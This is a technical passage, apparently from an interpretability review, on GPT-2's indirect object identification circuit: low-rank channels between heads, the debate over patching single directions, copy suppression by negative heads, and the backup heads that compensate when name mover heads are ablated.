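This could work through the induction heads' attention. In all of Wang and colleagues' templates, "and" joins the two names. The token after the repeated name's first occurrence is therefore "and" if that name came first, and something else, such as "went", if it came second. An induction head that attends to this token and copies information from it would pick up whether the repeated name came first or second without measuring any distance.

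The 43% of the signal that remains after the change to "alongside" is unexplained. The model may treat "alongside" partly as it treats "and", or the layers may carry other useful information, such as that the name has occurred before. The test also doesn't affect the duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3, so it mainly tests the induction heads' contribution.

### Low-rank channels between heads

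The position signal only has to distinguish first place from second, so a single direction in the residual stream could carry it, with the sign indicating the place. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such directions in GPT-2 small's weights.

They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how far one head writes where another reads:

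$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an S-inhibition head that acts on a name mover's query, $W_1$ is the S-inhibition head's OV matrix and $W_2$ is the name mover's QK matrix. The score was mostly noise when applied to whole matrices, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

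Merullo and colleagues then broke each matrix into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a rank-1 matrix that reads the input along one direction and writes along another, with strength $s_i$. A head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, but it has only 64 such terms because the head compresses its input to a vector of 64 numbers.

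Scoring each term separately made the signal clear. In head 8.6's connection to name mover 9.9, one term scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's terms. One or two terms also dominated in each of the other S-inhibition heads. Duplicate token head 3.0 similarly communicates with the S-inhibition heads through two terms. The method found no such low-rank channel between previous token heads and induction heads, whose connection runs through the keys.

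To check that the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted the top-scoring term from one S-inhibition head at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to S1. This generally reduced the difference by 7 to 14%, though the effect was weak for head 7.3. The reductions are modest because the other three S-inhibition heads still send their signals.

In a stronger test, they replaced an S-inhibition head's entire output with a chosen multiple of the direction its top term writes in. They used 200 sentences, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. For head 8.10, shifting the multiple one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and shifting it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The replacement vector came from the weights, so it did not depend on what the S-inhibition head computed from the sentence.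 The channel therefore carries a position rather than a name, which agrees with the larger coefficient Wang and colleagues found for position.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses a related decomposition to trace signals upstream in IOI prompts, starting from heads that attend to a specific token. It confirms by intervention that these signals affect later heads, though processing in between can sometimes noticeably change the result.

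The S-inhibition heads' role goes beyond pairs of names. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads are active in web text mainly in lists and in places where a repetition would be wrong. They devised a "laundry list" task, in which the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. One channel could no longer select among all the objects, but a three-dimensional space built from three terms could, with a separate region for each place in the list. The regions shrank and broke up at around nine or ten objects.

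Setting the channels to the region that corresponds to the right answer's place raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it brought accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The gain shows what the channels can represent, but the experimenters already knew the answer's place, so it doesn't show that the model could find the right region itself. Selection by exclusion is only one option. In a task about coloured objects, content gatherer heads instead bring information about the wanted item to the final position, and larger models can likewise select an item by a reference to it.

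### The dispute over patching one direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a single direction can succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally use, and they demonstrate this on the position signal. A successful patch therefore may not show how the model normally works.

Their method patches one coordinate of an activation and leaves the rest alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\text{act}_A$ and $\text{act}_B$ are a component's activations on prompts $A$ and $B$, the patched activation is

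$$\text{act}_B + \left(\mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_B\right)\mathbf{v}$$

The two prompts differ only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so a successful patch of the position signal should make the model predict the subject's name. Makelov and colleagues measure success by the fractional logit difference decrease, which is 0% if the patch changes nothing, 100% if it removes the model's preference for the correct name, and above 100% if it reverses that preference. They also report interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the wrong name.

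They tested three directions at END. The first, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{grad}}$, is the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. They found the second, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{resid}}$, in the same place with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They also used DAS to find the third, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{MLP}}$, in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP.

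| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| $\mathbf{v}_{\text{resid}}$ | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| $\mathbf{v}_{\text{resid}}$, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| $\mathbf{v}_{\text{grad}}$ | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| $\mathbf{v}_{\text{MLP}}$ | 46.7% | 4.2% |
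| $\mathbf{v}_{\text{MLP}}$, without the part the MLP's output matrix discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Patching the whole MLP has no useful effect, but patching one direction inside it, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{MLP}}$, removes almost half of the model's preference. This is possible because the MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768 and so discards at least 2,304 dimensions. The direction combines a part that varies strongly with the order of the names but is discarded by the matrix, and a part that passes through the matrix but hardly varies in normal use. The patch measures the difference between the prompts mostly along the discarded part, then writes that difference along both parts, which activates the one that is normally inactive.

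A network with one input $x$ and three hidden units shows the arithmetic. The hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output. If we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the sum of the first two directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for input 5, even though the patch left the third unit at 1.

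Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful representation may well extend into directions that the next layer ignores, and that the phenomenon is a fact about how networks represent information. Their example is the third hidden unit of the same small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the part of its direction that the output ignores and patch from 5 into 1 along the remainder, the output is 1.8, while the full patch gives 5. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the faithful direction would then count as an illusion.

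That figure depends on using the shortened vector as it is. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and here the remainder rescales to $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$. Patching along it adds $(4/\sqrt{5}) \times (5/\sqrt{5}) = 4$ to the output, which gives 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this result weakens it. The small network is a poor test for either side because its output depends on only one direction. After rescaling, every direction with some effect on the output would pass, including the one that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in this network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

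Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the measurements. An interchange accuracy of 4.2%, against a task accuracy of 91.6%, looks to them like a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can mislead: if a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50% but the model's behaviour is the same. That example assumes a model with almost no preference to begin with, whereas GPT-2 small normally has a strong preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues had also already argued that three components with such an effect would together change the prediction.

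The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues ran DAS and obtained an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether the MLP direction is a discovery or an error. The direction is misleading as an account of how the model normally picks a name, because the MLP as a whole does not contribute to that choice, but it partly works as a way to change the prediction.

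Wu and colleagues also found the position signal spread across heads. Training a direction on any single head of layer 8 gave an accuracy of 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together gave less than 20%, though leaving out either of them lowered accuracy the most. A direction trained at layer 7 on all the tokens before END reached only 3%, which fits less well with the chain described above, because S2 should hold the position signal by then. If the patch comes after layer 7's attention, heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already moved part of the signal from S2 to END, which could keep the prediction from changing.

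Merullo and colleagues tested their own channels against the objection by patching them between closely matched IOI prompts. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the wrong name in 35% of runs. Both figures are close to those for $\mathbf{v}_{\text{grad}}$ and far from those for the MLP. They had also found the channels in the weights, without training any direction to make a patch succeed, so training could not have assembled a dormant route.

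## Why do some heads push against the word they attend to?

Some attention heads lower the logit of the word they attend to. In GPT-2 small, this seems to happen mainly because earlier components copy words from the context too readily, and these heads correct for it. The evidence comes mostly from one head, 10.7.

### The negative name mover heads

Wang and colleagues found that the two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names from END just as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. To confirm this, they repeated the copy-score test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so that a head scores high if it strongly pushes a name down. The two heads had a negative copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

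Wang and colleagues guessed that the two heads help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes. They didn't test this, but the training loss makes it plausible. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose a model is choosing between two names and gives one of them a probability of 95%. Raising that name's logit by 2 raises its probability to 99.3%. If the name is right, the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01, but if it is wrong, the loss rises from 3.00 to 4.95. The increase lowers the average loss only if the name is right more than about 98% of the time, so a head that makes the model less confident can lower the average loss even if it usually reduces the probability of the right answer.

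### Copy suppression

IOI sentences show the negative heads only on names, and only where copying gives the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on. They argue that its main role is a general one, which they call copy suppression and divide into three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the context. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
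2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On IOI sentences, the name movers in layer 9 carry out the first step by raising the logit of "Mary" at END. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the prediction. This works against the right answer because the copied word happens to be the correct one here.

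The same mechanism may explain an earlier finding that, in repeated sequences of random tokens, a few heads lower the logit of the token that the induction heads predict. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on this "anti-induction" and on suppressing the indirect object in IOI sentences. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Since random tokens contain no names or grammar, the negative heads are unlikely to be specific to the IOI task.

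### How much of head 10.7 this explains

McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of text positions where removing the head raised the loss most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

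They then tested the weights, using the output of the first MLP as each context token's vector, much as the copy score does. They used the OV matrix to find which logits fall when the head attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell furthest. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

The test of the QK matrix used a token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a residual stream that already predicts that token. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key in the whole vocabulary was that token's own. The match was much weaker when the query imitated a token at the current position instead of a predicted one, so head 10.7 responds to what the model is about to predict. The comparison was needed because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that matches any token with itself,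 as a duplicate token head does, could also have produced the first result.

These tests feed the head idealised inputs. To see how much of its behaviour on real text the account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

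$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. A score of 100% means that the parts that were kept reproduce the head's whole effect. The last two rows of the table come from a stricter test in the preprint *Copy Suppression* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023).

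| What the test keeps of head 10.7 | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Only the push against the source token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only output from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions, on the 1% of positions where the head matters most | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
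| Both restrictions | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Head 10.7 scores highest on this test, at 76.9%, but many other heads in the last three layers score above 50%, so the test is fairly easy to pass. The two loss measures differ because positive and negative errors cancel in the first but not in the second. At a typical position, the account predicts the head's effect on the loss much less accurately than the 82% suggests.

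The main test is generous because it keeps the head's actual attention weights and only filters which tokens count, so it doesn't check whether the amount of attention each token gets can be predicted. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention from the predicted tokens alone, and the score fell to 25%. Part of the loss came from related words. For example, the head often attends to "prisons" when the model is about to predict "prison", and lowers the prediction of both words. The score rose to 61% when they allowed for this and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

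The same gap appears in the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each earlier component contributed to the difference between head 10.7's attention scores for the two names. The largest contributions came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, as copy suppression predicts. But slightly more than half of each name mover's contribution came from outside the unembedding direction of the correct name. The name movers therefore send head 10.7 some signal besides the prediction itself, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

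### Why a model would learn such heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why training produces negative heads, and call all three speculative. The first is similar to Wang and colleagues' hedging explanation. The direct effect of most heads is to concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens, while 10.7's direct effect spreads it out more than any other head's and also reduces the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues add that removing this direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Their measurement implies the opposite, so one of the two statements is probably a slip.

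The second explanation is that most words are more likely to appear once they have already appeared, so early heads learn to copy them and later heads correct the cases where copying is too crude. This would also explain why function words escape suppression, since seeing "of" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again. The third is that sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding makes the model tend to repeat the current token, and negative heads counteract this. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, even in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole reason.

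Their evidence comes from the finished model, and a head may form for one reason and later be useful for another. They suggest following models through training to see when negative heads appear. If they appear at the same time as the copying heads, that would favour the second explanation.

### A negative head that helps

In GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers, Merullo and colleagues found a head that helps with the IOI task by lowering the logit of the token it attends to. This head, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject (S2). In a sentence that introduces Matthew and Robert and ends "Robert gave a ring to", it lowers the logit of "Robert" and so widens the gap in favour of "Matthew". It had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head in the model.

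Path patching to the head's queries showed that the heads influencing where it attends are mostly different from those influencing the mover heads. The main ones are 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, while the mover heads rely on inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have the capacity to control the two kinds of head separately, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds attend to the indirect object.

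It isn't clear that head 19.1 performs copy suppression. A copy-suppression head should attend to whatever the model is about to predict, and by layer 19 several mover heads have already promoted "Matthew". McDougall and colleagues did find heads in GPT-2 medium that behave more like 10.7. They ran their QK test on all of the model's heads, and the two that stood out most were among the three with the most negative effect on IOI.

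### Is "negative" a property of the head or of the prompt?

The comparison between 10.7 and 19.1 separates two meanings of "negative". One is about the weights, and describes what happens to the logit of a token when the head attends to it. The other is about the outcome, and describes whether the head helps or hurts the right answer on a given prompt. Writing $d$ for how much more the head changes the attended name's logit than the other name's at full attention, its direct contribution to the logit difference is roughly

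$$d\,(A_{\text{IO}} - A_{\text{S}})$$

where $A_{\text{IO}}$ and $A_{\text{S}}$ are its attention to the indirect object and to both mentions of the subject. The invented copying head from the first section has $d = 4 - 1 = 3$. With attention of 0.60 and 0.15, it contributes +1.35. A head with every push reversed has $d = -3$ and contributes −1.35 with the same attention, but +1.35 if the two attention values trade places.

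| Head | Logit of the attended name | Attends mainly to | Effect on the IOI logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, GPT-2 small | raises | IO | raises |
| 10.7, GPT-2 small | lowers | IO | lowers |
| 19.1, GPT-2 medium | lowers | S2 | raises |

The head's weights determine the sign of $d$, which is fairly stable, with exceptions such as function words. In a different task, where GPT-2 medium has to name an object's colour, head 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and accounts for only about 1% of the logit difference. But when Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the wrong colours, it still lowered their logits.

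Whether a head helps depends on the prompt. On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 increased the loss at almost as many positions as it reduced it, although it helps on average. This isn't limited to negative heads. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 did harm at most positions but still helped on average. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes a head, 27.24, that contributes negatively only when the code needs three or four closing parentheses. A head that lowers the logit difference on one set of prompts may therefore be an ordinary copying head that attends to the wrong token.

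Negative contributions are also very common among smaller components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from single MLP units and single channels of attention heads, of which a GPT-2 small head has 64, in 18 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the median model, the total push against the predicted token was seven times the net push in its favour. In a model he trained on GPT-2 small's architecture, it was twenty times the net. Ratios this large mean that the supporting and opposing totals are nearly equal. If the net is 1 and the opposing total is 20, the supporting total is 21.

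Oskin argues that most of this opposing push is a side effect of how the model moves and organises information in the residual stream, and that it is spread thinly over thousands of components. To look for components dedicated to suppressing a particular token, he took pairs of positions in ordinary text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, and examined the losing prediction in each. In at least 95% of the pairs, the model pushed the losing token up overall, but pushed the winner up more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that most opposed the losing token made it win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and he reports that the same removal would help any other token as much.

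This result need not contradict copy suppression. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a predicted word, but the model's components together usually still favor that word, as with "Mary" in the IOI task. Oskin also didn't select pairs in which the losing word had appeared earlier in the text, as copy suppression requires. His measurement does mean that a negative contribution to one prediction is weak evidence that a component's role is to suppress. The case that 10.7 has this role rests on its weights, which, for most tokens in the vocabulary, lower a token's logit when the head attends to it.

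## Why does the model still answer correctly when its name mover heads are removed?

GPT-2 small still answers correctly without its name mover heads because other heads make up for most of the loss. When Wang and colleagues knocked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, the average logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the first round of path patching on the model without its name mover heads. Some heads that had helped only slightly were now the main contributors to the right answer. The negative name movers opposed it less than before, and head 10.7 even supported it. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

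### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup heads whose direct effect exceeded 2% with the name mover heads removed. Only four of the eight behave like ordinary name movers in the intact model.

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | attend to the indirect object and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | attend equally to the indirect object and to S1, and copy both |
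| 11.2 | attends more to S1 and mostly raises the subject's logit |
| 9.7 | attends to S2 |

Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 inconsistently. In their main text they say it copies the subject's name, but in their appendix they say it writes negatively, which would lower that name's logit.

A head's behaviour in the intact model poorly predicts what it does after the name movers are removed. For the minimality test, Wang and colleagues removed heads from their 26-head circuit one after another. With the three name movers gone, the circuit's logit difference was 2.11. Removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 in turn lowered it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49 and 1.37. Removing 11.2 next lowered it to 0.95, the largest of these five drops, although this head favours the wrong name in the intact model. The whole circuit's logit difference is 2.62 in the same list but 3.10 in the faithfulness test, so the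 size of each drop is more informative than the values themselves.

Removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 does not change the output of two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these two receive their input before any of the removed heads has written anything. Their measured effect can change only because later MLPs or the final normalisation process their output differently. The other six are in layers 10 and 11, so their output could change, but a larger measured effect does not by itself show that it does.

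### Completeness

The backup heads are the clearest reason for the completeness criterion, which asks whether the circuit $C$ stays close to the model $M$ when both lose the same heads. For a set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference and the backslash means "without".

Suppose again that a model has two separate sub-circuits joined by an OR, and that either one alone gives a logit difference of 3. If the circuit contains only the first sub-circuit and $K$ is all of it, removing $K$ leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the model with 3, because the second sub-circuit is intact. The incompleteness score is 3, the model's entire logit difference.

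A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The circuit passed on random sets and whole classes of heads but failed on sets found by a search that repeatedly drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one with the largest effect. On those sets, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.)

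Although these sets mix several classes of head, the four that Wang and colleagues list have something in common.

| Set | Name mover | Negative or backup | S-inhibition | Duplicate token | Induction | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9, 9.6 | | | | 5.8, 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 11.10, 10.7 | 8.6 | | 5.8 | 4.11 |
| 3 | | 10.7 | | | 5.5 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 11.10, 10.7, 11.2 | | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

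Every set includes at least one induction head and one previous token head, so the account of the circuit may be incomplete both in the early stage that detects the repeated name and at the output.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that circuits are incomplete mainly because standard searches miss OR gates. The paper classifies a component's incoming connections by how the component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

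In a one-layer model built to illustrate this, two heads each write a fixed number, and a function is applied to their total $x$. The function is $\max(0, x-1)$ for the AND gate, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ for the OR gate, and $\max(0, x)$ for the ADDER gate. Each head writes 1, except one head in the ADDER gate, which writes 1.5.

| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
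| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Activation patching can go in two directions, which correspond to two steps in this table. Noising corrupts one component in an intact run, which is the step from "both" to "one". Most search methods use noising, which detects AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates. Denoising restores one component in a corrupted run, which is the step from "neither" to "one". It detects OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates.

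When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), ACDC finds only one of them. ACDC deletes connections one by one, so it deletes the first head without any loss and then has to keep the second. Which head it reports therefore depends on the search order. EAP scores each connection while all the others are intact, so it finds neither head.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran both tests. They classed a connection as OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did. On GPT-2 small, they compared the resulting combined circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size. Removing the combined circuits did more damage on IOI and two other tasks. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, however, which Chen and colleagues concede makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

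In the IOI task, the OR gates nearly always joined heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup head. This fits the presence of induction heads in the damaging sets above. By contrast, the three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate, as expected, because the logits are a sum.

Name movers and their backups therefore differ from the OR gate in the toy model, where both heads always write the same number and the component that receives it cannot exceed 1. The logits have no such limit. The logit difference persists when the name movers are removed because other heads change their contributions, and a search can detect that change only after removing the name movers.

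### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a search of this kind in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The researcher supplies a "primary set" $S$, here the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much removing $u$ changes the model's output, first with $S$ in place and then with $S$ removed. The heads whose effect grows the most are the likely backups.

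Write $z_0$ for the intact model's logits at END and $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set of heads $M$. The two effects of head $u$ are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and its score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The size of a change $v$ in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_t$ and averaged over prompts:

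$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t\, v_t$$

Adding the same amount to every token's logit does not change this measure, because the softmax cancels it. The measure gives more weight to tokens the model gives higher probability, and computing it does not require knowing the correct answer.

As an invented example, suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of one half. Removing a backup head lowers Mary's logit by 0.2 in the intact model and by 1 after the name movers are removed. The two variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so the score is 0.24. A head that lowers Mary's logit by 1 in both cases matters more overall, but its score is 0 because its effect does not grow.

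The method needs the second measurement because a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small constructed example, in which the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a\right] w$$

Here $w$ is the push towards the right answer, $q$ is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not, and $a$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is, so removing the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero. The same is true of a head that does not appear in the formula. Any score computed from a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rate the two heads equally. When $q = 0$, removing the backup removes $w$, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

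### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 GPT-2 small heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight documented backups fell in the ranking. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | Removes the name movers first? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
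| Effect of removing the head alone | no | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, a gradient-based estimate of that effect | no | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | yes | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects, not their difference | yes | 0.984 |
| Similarity of the head's activity to the name movers' | no | 0.93 |
| Attention from END to the indirect object | no | 0.96 |

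A score of 0.941 means that, on average, about 8 of the 133 other heads outrank a backup, compared with about 45 for AtP\*. Even so, only four of the eight backups rank in the top eight.

The proof covers only measurements of a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect, and real backups are not completely dormant, so other measurements on the intact model can still find them. The two measurements in the last two rows found the backups about as well as conditional co-ablation did. The attention measurement requires knowing what a name mover looks like, so it would not help with an unfamiliar circuit, but the similarity measurement needs only the list of name movers.

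Testing on the documented backups also favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues found those heads by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five heads, chosen for their attention, copying and small direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for removing each head alone.

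The ranking depends on which heads one removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. Removing these sets first, instead of the name movers, gave an average score of about 0.40, which is below chance.

### What replaces the name movers

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured the direct contribution of each group of heads before and after the removal.

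| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| **Whole model's logit difference** | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution tripled, but the other 133 heads compensated for slightly more of the loss. Together, those 133 heads had opposed the right answer before the removal and supported it afterward. They include the two negative name movers, so the change agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw in head 10.7. Gong and colleagues do not say how much of the change comes from those two heads.

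The fall in the logit difference is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported, and the starting value is lower too. The two experiments differ in several ways:

- **Ablation.** Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation.
- **Sentences.** Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts per run, all from one template with the indirect object first. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each with both orders of the names.

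The lower starting value must come from the choice of sentences, because it was measured on the undamaged model. The larger fall could come from either the sentences or the ablation method, and Gong and colleagues do not report the logit difference under mean ablation.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the backups' response to the knockout, which the backups' larger contribution afterward does not prove. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by a further 0.90 when they instead held the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, and by 0.27 with eight random heads, though the random result varied widely between runs.

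The test shows that the responses matter, but it does not identify which heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP\*, none of them a documented backup, caused damage of 1.36. Gong and colleagues also froze single heads and compared the damage with each head's conditional co-ablation score. With the name movers as the primary set, the rank correlation was only about 0.20.

The name movers and their backups compensate for each other, so removing both groups does much more damage than removing either one. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, found a similar pattern in sets of four to ten heads drawn from the name movers, backups and negative heads. Adding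 up the heads' separate effects predicted the drop in logit difference with an average error of 0.486, and allowing for interactions between the three groups reduced the error to 0.395. Including only the interaction between name movers and negative heads worked just as well, so the improvement is not evidence about the backups specifically.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete, using a narrower measure than the one from 2022. They removed the name movers and compared how much the logit difference fell in the circuit and in the full model. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit, and 0.24 when their own top eight heads replaced the published backups. Using the eight heads with the largest effect after the knockout reduced the gap to 0.18, although only one of those eight is a documented backup.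 These gaps are not comparable with 3.09, which is the worst case over many sets of removed heads.

With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model still answered correctly 71% of the time.

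## Do backup heads change their behaviour after an ablation, or only appear to?

Some backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute more after the name movers are ablated, while others have about the same effect as before. The largest change is in negative head 10.7, which stops lowering the score of the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether the backups' response is already active in the intact model or begins only when the name movers fail.

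An ablation leaves every other head's weights as they were and changes only their inputs. The question is therefore what rule connects a later head's contribution to the signal that went missing. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates the difficulty with a toy model in which one component writes $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

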